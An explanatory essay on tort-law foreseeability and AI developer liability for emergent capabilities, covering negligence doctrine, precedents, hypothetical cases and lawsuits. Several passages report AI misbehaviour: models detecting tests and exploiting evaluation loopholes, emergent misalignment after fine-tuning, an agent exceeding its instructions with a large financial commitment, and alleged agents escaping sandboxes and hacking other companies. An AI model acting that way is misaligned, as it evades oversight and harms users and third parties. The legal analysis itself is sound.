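# Foreseeability and the responsibility of AI developers for emergent capabilities

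## What emergent capabilities and foreseeability mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build their most capable models by training them on very large quantities of data rather than writing instructions for each task. As a result, a model sometimes has abilities that nobody intended to give it. Some of these abilities are dangerous. For example, a model that learned to write ordinary software may also be able to break into computer networks. When such an ability leads to someone's injury, that person may sue the developer, and the developer may reply that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

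Lawyers treat that reply as a question of foreseeability, and they have four main ways of dealing with it. Under a test of reasonable foreseeability, the developer is liable if a reasonable person in its position would have anticipated a harm of this kind. A development-risk defence excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under strict liability, the developer is liable however careful it was. Legislators can also write the developer's duties into statute, so that a court mainly considers whether the developer carried them out.

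### How developers train and release a model

Most general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and the model gradually learns patterns that no engineer wrote into it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific task. Developers then refine it in post-training,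 for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. They also use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images so that it reads them better.

Developers turn a model into a product by combining it with a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. They often also add "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan ahead, use tools and act on the world. When they release the model, they can keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, and can still change or withdraw the model later. If they publish the weights instead, anyone can run or fine-tune the model, which is then said to have open weights, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

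New abilities can appear at several of these points. Pre-training is the obvious one, but Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This is awkward for a court because someone with no connection to the developer may bring out a dangerous ability, possibly long after release.

### What makes a capability emergent

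An emergent capability is an ability that a model shows although nobody specifically trained it to have it, and that smaller or earlier models did not clearly show. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the study of language models, adapting it from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on the test, even as the computing power used in training grew by several orders of magnitude. At 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion. The same ability can therefore emerge at different sizes in different models, and Wei and colleagues add that better training data may bring it out in a smaller model.

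The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that academic authors most often define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues uses a stricter definition, under which emergent capabilities arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". For legal purposes it is better to leave unpredictability out, because otherwise every emergent capability would be unforeseeable by definition and the question of foreseeability would always be decided in the developer's favor. An ability can be new without being very surprising, and researchers still dispute how far sudden jumps in ability are real and how far they result from the way testers score the answers.

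### Capability, propensity and harm

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. The difference matters whenever a developer cites its test results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". A test records only performance, meaning whether the model succeeded on that occasion. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, and when it is weak, a failed test is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

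A system's propensities can cause harm even when its capabilities are ordinary. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives risk aversion as an example, since a system that is too reckless, or too cautious to act, fails at tasks it has the skill to complete. Safety researchers worry most about misalignment, a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

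Capabilities and propensities are not harms in themselves. A model's skill at finding flaws in software harms no one until someone, or the model itself acting as an agent, uses it to attack a real network. Defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws. A developer may therefore know all about a capability and still fail to foresee the harm. It may also expect criminals to misuse its next model without knowing which of the model's abilities they will find useful.

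### How a civil claim works

A person who sues over an injury usually relies on tort law, which provides remedies for wrongful harm outside contract. The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant in the United States must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it (for instance, by driving while looking at a phone), that the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the damage. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough for liability to be fair. The second requirement, called proximate cause, usually excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have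 anticipated. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a study of US negligence law and AI agents, finds that courts use foreseeability to decide duty and breach as well as proximate cause.

Strict liability does not require the claimant to show carelessness. US courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, which remain highly risky even when done carefully. Product liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. People often describe it as strict, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mixture, with some rules that come close to negligence. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, summarises a July 2026 legal statement from an expert group of which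 he is a member. According to the statement, a purely software-based AI system is probably not a product in English law. Whittaker also notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so much of the argument about developers relies on analogy.

All of this applies after harm has occurred, while regulation applies beforehand. A legislature or agency tells companies what precautions to take, and can fine a company that ignores the rules even if nobody has been injured. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges often treat breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, while compliance is normally only evidence of reasonable care. Compliance protects the developer outright only if the legislature has created a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability once it has met stated requirements.

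### Four questions within "was it foreseeable?"

Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay for it seems unfair. Separating four questions removes some of the vagueness: foreseeable by whom, when, with what probability, and under what description. Two lawyers who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about foreseeability because they are answering different questions.

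In negligence, courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a company cannot escape liability by showing that its managers never thought of the danger. Courts also hold it to constructive knowledge, meaning what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The reasonable-person standard can help developers too. Abungu recounts legal scholar Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who built a model cannot foresee its behaviour, it is hard to see how a reasonable person could. A development-risk defence refers to the state of scientific and technical knowledge rather than to what one company knew.

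US courts judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, and Abungu stresses how careful they are to exclude hindsight. But an AI developer acts more than once. It decides to start a training run, to release the model and, if it hosts the model itself, to keep it running each day. Users' reports in June may reveal a danger that nobody could have foreseen in January. By then, a developer that published the weights can do little except warn people.

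Almost any disaster is foreseeable in the weak sense that someone can imagine it. Courts require more than that, though they do not use a fixed percentage. According to Abungu, US juries consider how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. A small chance of many deaths can therefore require more care than a large chance of a scratched car.

The claimant usually describes the event broadly and the developer narrowly. The claimant says that a cyberattack was foreseeable. The developer says that nobody could have foreseen this exploit, in this piece of hospital software, with the help of tools that did not exist when the model was released. Both describe the same event, but the broad description must be at least as likely as the narrow one because it also covers every other route to a cyberattack. The court's choice of description therefore largely determines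 how probable it will consider the event.

US courts are inconsistent about how specifically a defendant must have been able to foresee a harm. When deciding whether conduct was careless, most do not require that the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, yet both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. When deciding proximate cause, juries look more closely at the particular injury and how it came about, so a harm that counted as foreseeable when deciding carelessness can be found unforeseeable at this stage.

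### Three invented cases

The three hypothetical cases below make the competing standards easier to compare. The first two have some support in research.

In Case A, a developer runs a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests what a model can do and tends to do. The tests find no dangerous hacking ability, and the developer releases the model. Months later, users bring out the ability with new tools. Someone uses it to attack a hospital network, and a patient dies. Such a miss is plausible. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends mostly on the date at which foreseeability is judged and how specifically the harm is described. On the day of release, the developer had clean results for this model, but experts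 had long warned that AI models in general might assist cyberattacks.

In Case B, a developer publishes a model with open weights. A stranger fine-tunes it on narrow, harmless-looking data. The new model gives dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to that data, and a user who follows it is injured. This is strictly an emergent propensity rather than an emergent capability, since the original model may always have been able to give bad advice.

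Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the experiment that uncovered it in 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes why such narrow training has such broad effects as an open question. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it in most cases. In Case B, however, the stranger decides when to stop the fine-tuning, and the developer may never learn that the new model exists.

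In Case C, the developer sees a dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 test runs but releases the model anyway, and the behaviour injures someone. The developer cannot say that the danger was unknown, so the dispute is about probability. If the tests resembled ordinary use and people used the model a million times a day, even a rate of 0.02% would produce the behaviour about 200 times a day. That rate is uncertain because it is based on only two sightings, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,400. The testers may also have been trying to provoke the behaviour, in which case ordinary users would meet it less often than the tests suggest.

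## The case for reasonable foreseeability

Judges have applied negligence law to railways, asbestos and anaesthetics, all of which injured people in ways that few had expected. Supporters of reasonable foreseeability think judges can also apply it to emergent capabilities. In their view, a developer is liable for an injury if a reasonable developer would have anticipated that general kind of harm and taken a precaution that the defendant did not. This holds even if the defendant did not predict the particular ability that led to the injury.

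Negligence also covers far more of a developer's work than product liability does. A company can be careless in testing a model, protecting its weights from theft, publishing those weights, or using the model internally before release. Courts in negligence cases can also consider a model's benefits, including benefits to people who never pay for it, because reasonable care may not require a precaution that would make the model useless.

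Much depends on how broadly the court describes the "general kind" of harm, and the question can arise at each stage of a claim.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The best-known American case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected a dropped parcel to endanger someone in her position. William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to everyone else, and that foreseeability matters later, when a jury considers whether the careless act and the injury are closely enough connected.

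Whether foreseeability belongs to duty or to breach and proximate cause affects who decides the case. Judges decide duty and can dismiss a claim before trial, while juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. According to Abungu, most state courts still treat foreseeability as part of duty. They disagree about what the defendant must have been able to foresee. Jonathan Cardi surveyed every US jurisdiction and found courts split almost evenly between those that look to the harm, the harm to this claimant, the risk, or foreseeability in general.

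The American Law Institute, an association of judges, practitioners and professors, agrees with Andrews. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of the common law that courts often adopt, although it does not bind them. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, and judges may make exceptions only for whole classes of cases, on grounds of principle or policy. In comment j to that section, the institute advises judges not to consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, because foreseeability depends so heavily on the facts of each case. Arizona and Wisconsin are among the states that follow this approach.

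Section 3, on breach, lists the factors that juries already weigh: the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, and the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, omitting the precaution is careless when B < PL.

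Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on another month of tests for hacking ability. It estimates that the tests, and the safeguards they would prompt, would lower the chance of a major attack on a hospital network by one percentage point, and that such an attack would cause $500 million of damage. The tests would prevent an expected loss of $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), which is more than they cost, so a reasonable developer would run them. Juries rarely do this calculation, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the probability, but the formula shows that they are comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

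Reasonable foreseeability also helps a court decide how broadly to describe a risk, because the description can cover everything the precaution would guard against. Suppose a developer counts only the chance that its model will be used for one particular exploit in one piece of hospital software. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 and the loss would be $500 million, the expected loss is $5,000 and testing the model looks wasteful. But the tests would guard against every attack that the model's hacking ability makes possible, so the developer should count all of them.

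Section 29 applies similar reasoning to proximate cause. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. In one of the institute's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone. The gun's weight played no part in making his conduct careless, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Similarly, a developer that skipped its hacking tests could be liable for a cyberattack on a hospital using its model, but skipping those tests would not make it liable for the model's bad advice about mushrooms.

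### How broadly to describe the harm

British judges worked through the problem of description in several cases from the 1950s and 1960s. These decisions do not bind American courts, but the contrasts between them are unusually clear.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps inside. It fell down the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but still found for the boy because a reasonable person would have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp. He had been burned, although more badly and in a less predictable way.

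*The Wagon Mound* (1961) reached the opposite result. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and molten metal from welding at a nearby wharf set it alight. On the evidence at trial, the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the company was not liable for the fire. The company could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, as it did, but fire was a different kind of damage.

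The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim, known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), and won. They presented different evidence, which led the Privy Council to conclude that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire. Because stopping the spill would have involved no expense, even a small risk was enough to require action. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue this themselves, because if the oil was obviously flammable, their own welding was careless, and that could have defeated their claim under New South Wales law at the time.

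Emergent capabilities could produce either result. If a developer knows that its model can find flaws in software, and someone exploits a new type of flaw that the model finds, the case resembles *Hughes*, where a known danger behaved in an unexpected way. A developer whose translation model turned out to be good at designing pathogens could more plausibly rely on the first *Wagon Mound* decision. *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* would still be a problem for that developer if competent researchers had known of a small risk that it could have removed at little expense.

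The developer's best precedent is probably *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two patients became paralysed in 1947 after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that it had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession did not learn of this danger until 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice once the danger was known could expect to be found negligent.

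### What a developer ought to have known

A developer cannot rely on *Roe* if it was ignorant only because it did not look. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation for more than 30 years and died of asbestos disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), his family obtained a judgment against the manufacturers. The federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with research, and test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants. None of the companies had tested the effect of their products on the workers who installed them. The successful claim was strict product liability for failing to warn, but the court decided it by considering what the manufacturers could have foreseen, so the case is also useful in negligence.

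Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets a somewhat lower standard than *Borel*. A reasonable AI modeller would know the techniques that prudent modellers commonly use, but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. Suppose someone publishes a better elicitation method two months before a release. The expert described in *Borel* would know about it, while Choi's modeller might reasonably wait to adopt it. *Borel* seems the better guide for the largest developers, which produce much of the cutting-edge research themselves. Choi's standard suits a small company or a hobbyist, although courts would have to be willing to treat them differently from the largest developers.

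Developers may also argue that they tested as thoroughly as everyone else, but industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care, and the court makes the final decision. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Hand held these owners responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

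Choi accepts this as the general rule but suggests that AI might be an exception. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school is not negligent just because most doctors disagree. AI practices change quickly and vary between applications, so a standard based on custom would leave room for different approaches. It would also make experts testify about what the custom is, and companies would remain liable for plainly unacceptable practices. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so the likely defendants would largely be setting the standard for themselves. Hand's rule is safer, at least until the field has something like medicine's independent professional bodies.

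### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu makes the most detailed argument for adapting foreseeability to AI. The argument covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision.

The argument starts with what computer scientists call abstraction. Engineers specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies water, beans and coffee, but not where the water comes from. Abungu then argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI models result from such choices. Developers choose enormous neural networks over decision trees or rule-based systems, which people can follow, because the networks are more accurate. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and knowingly give up control over how the model earns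 it.

The moral premise is that a company that profits from making a system hard to predict should not be able to use that unpredictability to escape liability. Abungu compares this to cases in which a defendant's own conduct deprived the claimant of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say what had happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the missing lifeguard was not the cause.

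The remaining premises determine where the law should change. Tort law has long given bodily injury more weight than financial loss. Juries already handle complicated science, and the existing rules on breach and proximate cause give both sides a fair chance. Abungu argues that the obstacle is duty, because some judges examine the facts so closely at that stage that claims fail before a jury hears them. Oregon courts presume a duty and need not change. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume one unless policy weighs against it, and should make exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. New York courts examine each case in detail. They should instead treat personal injury as foreseeable whenever it results from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

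Abungu illustrates the difference with an agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies as a result. Under the detailed approach, the developer can argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and may win before trial. Under the broad approach, the claim reaches a jury, and the developer can still show that it tested the agent carefully.

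The premise about design choices is the weakest. One objection is that emergent behaviour is intrinsic to these systems, so abstraction may hide it but does not produce it. Abungu replies that deep learning is itself a continuation of abstraction, and that more thoughtful choices could reduce opacity considerably. That is true of some products; a bank, for example, may be able to use a simple scoring model instead of a neural network. But nobody knows how to build a decision tree that writes software as a large language model does, so for most general-purpose models the real alternative is to build no model at all. In negligence cases, courts usually examine how carefully someone carried on an activity, and much less often whether they should have started it.

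A developer that knows its model is unpredictable has reason to take more care, whether or not a more predictable design was available. If it releases the model knowing that it cannot list all the model's abilities, it has already foreseen that some of them may be dangerous. Choi argues that even when a system is so unpredictable that nobody could foresee the specific harm, its developer probably remains responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls".

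Florida's courts already treat foreseeability differently under duty and proximate cause, much as Abungu recommends. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty exists when the defendant's conduct foreseeably creates a broad "zone of risk" for other people. Whether the defendant could foresee the specific injury is a question of proximate cause.

### Where the law needs to change

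Several scholars agree with the broad description but disagree about what else the law needs. Abungu reports that Maarten Herbosch, in a 2025 law-and-economics analysis, wants targeted refinements to negligence and would allow liability whenever a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when they assess proximate cause. Choi also thinks that the precise manner of injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature, and rejects the idea that the model could be an intervening actor that breaks the chain of causation.

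Choi and Abungu differ over duty. Choi says that defendants usually don't contest it, because courts increasingly recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks. If so, Abungu's reform addresses a rare problem. But Choi also expects some courts to find no duty towards distant victims whom a developer could not have had in mind at release. In at least one prominent case, over a shooting at Florida State University, a developer has argued in its defence that it owed no duty. Abungu's concern therefore seems justified, at least in states that examine the facts closely when deciding whether a duty exists.

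A proposed malfunction doctrine would help claimants at the breach stage. Claimants often cannot say what the developer did wrong because the company holds the evidence. In product liability, if a new car's brakes fail in ordinary driving, many courts let the jury infer a defect without direct proof. The doctrine would extend this inference to negligence. If an AI system injures someone by doing something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, such as theft or deceit, the claimant could reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness. The developer could then respond with evidence of the care it took.

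The inference from a failure to a mistake is weaker for AI than for brakes. New brakes seldom fail unless somebody made a mistake, whereas nobody has shown that a carefully trained model never deceives anyone. The better argument for the doctrine is that it gives the company holding the training and test records a strong reason to produce them. The doctrine would do little for people injured by misuse. A model that helps a criminal write an exploit has done what its user asked, and the claimant would still need to show what the developer should have done differently.

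### Several defendants, and the problem of hindsight

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, objects that a broad description of harm may establish that a developer owed a duty, which is the easy part of the dispute, but does not show how to divide the blame when several people contributed. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Both he and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, but a court could not determine from that alone how much each should pay.

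Yao proposes reconstructing the event from the log of what the user and the agent did. The court would check what goal the user set, whether the harmful step served that goal and fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation. A developer would bear more of the loss if its agent could make large financial commitments unprompted, as would a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

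The objection is correct, but it is a weak argument against reasonable foreseeability, which was never meant to divide fault. Most American states already have juries assign each party a percentage of the fault, and logs would give them better evidence for doing so. Logs are less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because someone who runs the model on a private computer may keep no record, and the developer cannot make them keep one.

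Hindsight is a more serious problem. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a flood risk to two groups. Three-quarters of those who judged the risk before knowing the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions by the city. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to take them. Broad categories could make this worse, because after any accident involving AI, somebody can name a category that includes it.

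The division between stages gives some protection. A broad category establishes only that the developer had to take care. To prove breach, the claimant must identify a precaution, such as a particular test or a delayed release, and show that it looked worthwhile given the information available at the time. Test plans, internal messages and published research are dated, so the jury can see what the developer knew and when. If there are few records, jurors are more likely to reason backwards from the injury, and a careful developer may lose.

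Even with a perfectly fair jury, negligence would leave some victims without compensation, because a developer that took all reasonable care is not liable when its agent injures someone. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he considers whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

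### The lawsuits against developers

No American court appears to have decided, after a trial, whether a developer should have foreseen an emergent capability. Most cases involve chatbots and vulnerable or violent users, and the rulings so far have come early in the litigation.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the judge did not decide whether the company foresaw the death or should have. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered that question.

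In September 2026, OpenAI raised foreseeability in a Florida federal court, where a woman had sued it, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court to dismiss the suit because it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. This argument describes what had to be foreseen narrowly, as one man's plan. A claimant would more naturally describe it broadly, as the use of chatbots by some people to prepare violence. If Florida law applies, *McCain* makes the broad description relevant to duty and the narrow one to proximate cause. A survivor of the attack filed a second suit in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT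 helped plan fatal campus attack*. The court seems not to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December.

The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, include an allegation that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the danger. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes the province's claim that OpenAI staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police. If the province proves this, it will not need to argue about what a reasonable company would have discovered. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and their families. Even a victory for the claimants would establish little about emergent capabilities,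 because the dispute is about what the company knew of a user, not whether the model had acquired a surprising new ability.

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. A negligence claim would not have suited them because, as Choi explains, risky conduct without an injury is not enough.

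The groups' evidence would still be useful in a negligence case because much of it consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. American courts generally let claimants use a party's own statements against it.

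These warnings prove more about duty than about breach. They make it very hard for a developer to argue at the duty stage that cyberattacks or biological attacks were unimaginable. At the breach stage, Amodei's 25% refers to the future of AI in general, so it can't serve as the probability that a particular model will injure someone. The insurance warning is evidence of the size of the possible loss (L in Hand's formula), not its probability. Some statements also have little to do with the defendant as a company. For example, the groups quote remarks that Sam Altman made in early 2015, before OpenAI existed.

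Records of actual incidents are stronger evidence. The groups allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. Swenson also reports that ChatGPT hacked another AI company on its own that month. In a lawsuit over a later model, a developer could hardly argue that an unprompted break-in by an AI agent was an unforeseeable kind of event, though it could still argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

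### Deciding Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the developer's tests found no dangerous hacking ability, and months later someone used the model to attack a hospital. The developer owed a duty, since experts had long warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attacker's crime would not excuse the developer, because the possibility of such crimes was the reason to test for hacking ability. Whether the release was careless depends on the quality of the tests. If the testers used the tools and prompts that a capable attacker would have used at the time, the developer is in the position of the hospital in *Roe*. If they tried only simple prompts even though published research showed that better tools brought out much more hacking ability, *Borel* applies, and under *The T.J. Hooper* the developer could not rely on the fact that its competitors' tests were equally weak.

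The developer's responsibilities continue after release. Under section 10 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller must warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a useful warning, and on whether the risk is serious enough to justify the cost. Not every state recognises this duty, and a model may not be a product. Section 39 of the general restatement is another possible basis for a duty. It requires someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk to take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was blameless.

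If the original tests were reasonable, liability in Case A therefore depends on when the first warning signs appeared. The developer is not liable if the attack on the hospital was the first sign of the danger, but it probably is if users had reported the ability weeks earlier and it did nothing. If the developer hosts the model, continuing to offer it unchanged is a new decision that a jury can judge. If it published the weights and could only warn people, the patient's family would have to prove that a warning would have led the hospital to protect itself in time.

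In Case B, a stranger fine-tuned a published model on narrow data, and the new model gave dangerous advice. Before researchers described emergent misalignment in 2025, the developer could rely on *Roe*. Since then, an expert developer should know that such fine-tuning can sometimes have broad effects. The claimant must still identify a precaution the developer should have taken, most obviously a warning to people who fine-tune the model. Choi thinks the argument for unforeseeability is stronger when a third party has retrained a model and it behaves very differently, and Abungu would let juries consider whether the fine-tuning went far enough to absolve the original developer. In most versions of Case B, the stranger, not the developer, should be liable. The result could change if the developer had found that its own model was unusually susceptible and had told nobody, although the claimant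 would need to show that the stranger would have acted on a warning.

In Case C, the developer saw the dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 test runs and released the model anyway, so the dispute is about breach. Suppose the model is used a million times a day, one in every 10,000 occurrences of the behaviour causes an injury, and the average loss per injury is $1 million. At the observed rate, the behaviour occurs about 200 times a day and the expected loss is $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. A filter that prevented the behaviour for $3 million a year would cost less than the expected loss, so leaving it out would be careless.

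The developer might reply that two sightings are very little evidence. Over the 95% confidence interval for the rate, the expected loss runs from about $0.9 million to $26 million a year, so at the low end the filter would cost more than it saved. But the developer could have narrowed that range before release by running the same tests another 100,000 times. If those runs were cheap, releasing the model without them was careless. A better defence is that the testers were trying to provoke the behaviour, but the developer would need evidence about how people actually use the model.

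## The case for a development-risk defence

In negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, and the injured person bears the loss. Under European product liability law, the producer must pay if a defective product injures someone, even if it took reasonable care, with only a few exceptions. One is the development-risk defence, which applies if the producer can prove that no one could have discovered the defect at the time.

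Supporters consider this a fair division of risk. The producer pays for any defect that science could have revealed, even if a reasonable company would not have spent the money to look for it. The victim bears the loss only when science could not have revealed the defect.

### Thalidomide and the 1985 directive

The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe limb defects before the company withdrew it in 1961. The children's families struggled to prove negligence, partly because experts disagreed about whether the tests of the period would have revealed the danger.

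The thalidomide disaster persuaded many lawyers that compensation should not depend on fault, but they disagreed about who should pay for a danger that no one could have discovered. In 1976 West Germany made drug companies liable for such dangers, and the European Commission proposed the same rule for all products. In Britain, a royal commission under Lord Pearson agreed in 1978, warning that the victims of another such disaster could otherwise go uncompensated. Margaret Thatcher's government and much of industry wanted a development-risk defence.

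The member states compromised in the Product Liability Directive of 1985 (Directive 85/374/EEC). Article 7(e) gave producers the defence, and Article 15 allowed each state to leave it out. Finland and Luxembourg left it out for all products. Others left it out only where they thought the danger was greatest: Spain for food and medicines, France for products made from the human body, and Germany for genetically modified organisms.

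### How strict the test is

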